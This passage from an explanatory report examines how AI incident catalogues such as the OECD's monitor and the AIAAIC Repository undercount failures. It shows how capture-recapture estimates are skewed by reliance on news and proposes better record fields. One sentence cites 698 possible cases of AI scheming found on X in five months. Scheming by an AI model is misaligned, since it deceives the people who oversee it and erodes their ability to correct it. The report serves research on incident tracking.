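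The OECD notes on the home page of its incident monitor, *AIM*, that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because a surge in articles about new products would lower it even if systems failed as often as before. None of the catalogues collects the usage figures needed to work out a failure rate.

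### Estimating what is missing

Researchers who study wildlife or disease often estimate a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose one catalogue lists 400 AI incidents, another lists 300, and 120 appear in both. The first catalogue therefore contains 40 percent of the incidents in the second (120 of 300). If it also contains 40 percent of all incidents, the total is:

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

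The two catalogues together list 580 different incidents (400 + 300 − 120), so on this estimate both have missed another 420.

The formula assumes that appearing in one catalogue makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Catalogues that rely on the news break this assumption. Suppose 5,000 incidents happened and the press covered 1,000 of them. One catalogue picks up 40 percent of the covered incidents and the other picks up 30 percent, independently of each other. They list 400 and 300 incidents and share 120, so the formula again gives 1,000. This estimate includes only the incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 4,000.

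Famous incidents lower the estimate further. Suppose both catalogues list the 100 best-known of the 1,000 covered incidents. The first catalogue also lists 300 of the other 900, and the second lists 200. About 67 of those 900 will appear in both by chance, which brings the overlap to 167. The formula now gives about 720 incidents, fewer than the 1,000 the press covered.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the person comparing the lists recognises only 80 of the 120 shared incidents, perhaps because the titles differ, the estimate rises to 1,500. Duplicates within one list can also inflate it. Careful matching would fix these errors, but both lists would still depend on news.

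The real catalogues seem to overlap heavily. According to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, the AIAAIC Repository includes most of the incidents in the other two. With that much overlap, the formula would put the total number of incidents worldwide at less than twice the number in the repository. That is hard to believe, because a search of posts on X found 698 possible cases of scheming and related behaviour in five months.

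A more useful comparison would check a catalogue against records that don't depend on the news, such as complaints to a regulator. If investigators confirmed 200 AI failures from such complaints and found only 10 of them in the catalogue, the catalogue would contain about 5 percent of failures of that kind. The US health inspectors checked hospitals' records in a similar way.

### What a better record would need

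The most useful addition to incident databases would be a field for the first source of each failure, separate from the outlet that reported it and the person who submitted it. The record could also name whoever confirmed the failure, measured how common it was, showed what the company knew or brought about a change. Researchers could then apply the five tests to hundreds of cases instead of a few famous ones.

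Each record also needs the dates when the failure happened, when it became public and when the database added it. The first two dates would show which failures stay hidden longest. A reference number shared by all three catalogues would make duplicates and overlaps much easier to find.

Editors should also mark how certain each detail is. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database that already does this for technical causes, separating known causes from possible ones and keeping the passage that supports each judgement. The same approach would work for first sources. Some details will remain unknown because a company may have deleted the logs or never kept them.

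To correct its bias towards news, a catalogue needs cases from courts, regulators, complaint lines and companies, and searches in more languages. Better data fields would not correct that bias. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Until then, anyone who submits a case to a public database can help by including the original post, court filing or test result along with the news article.
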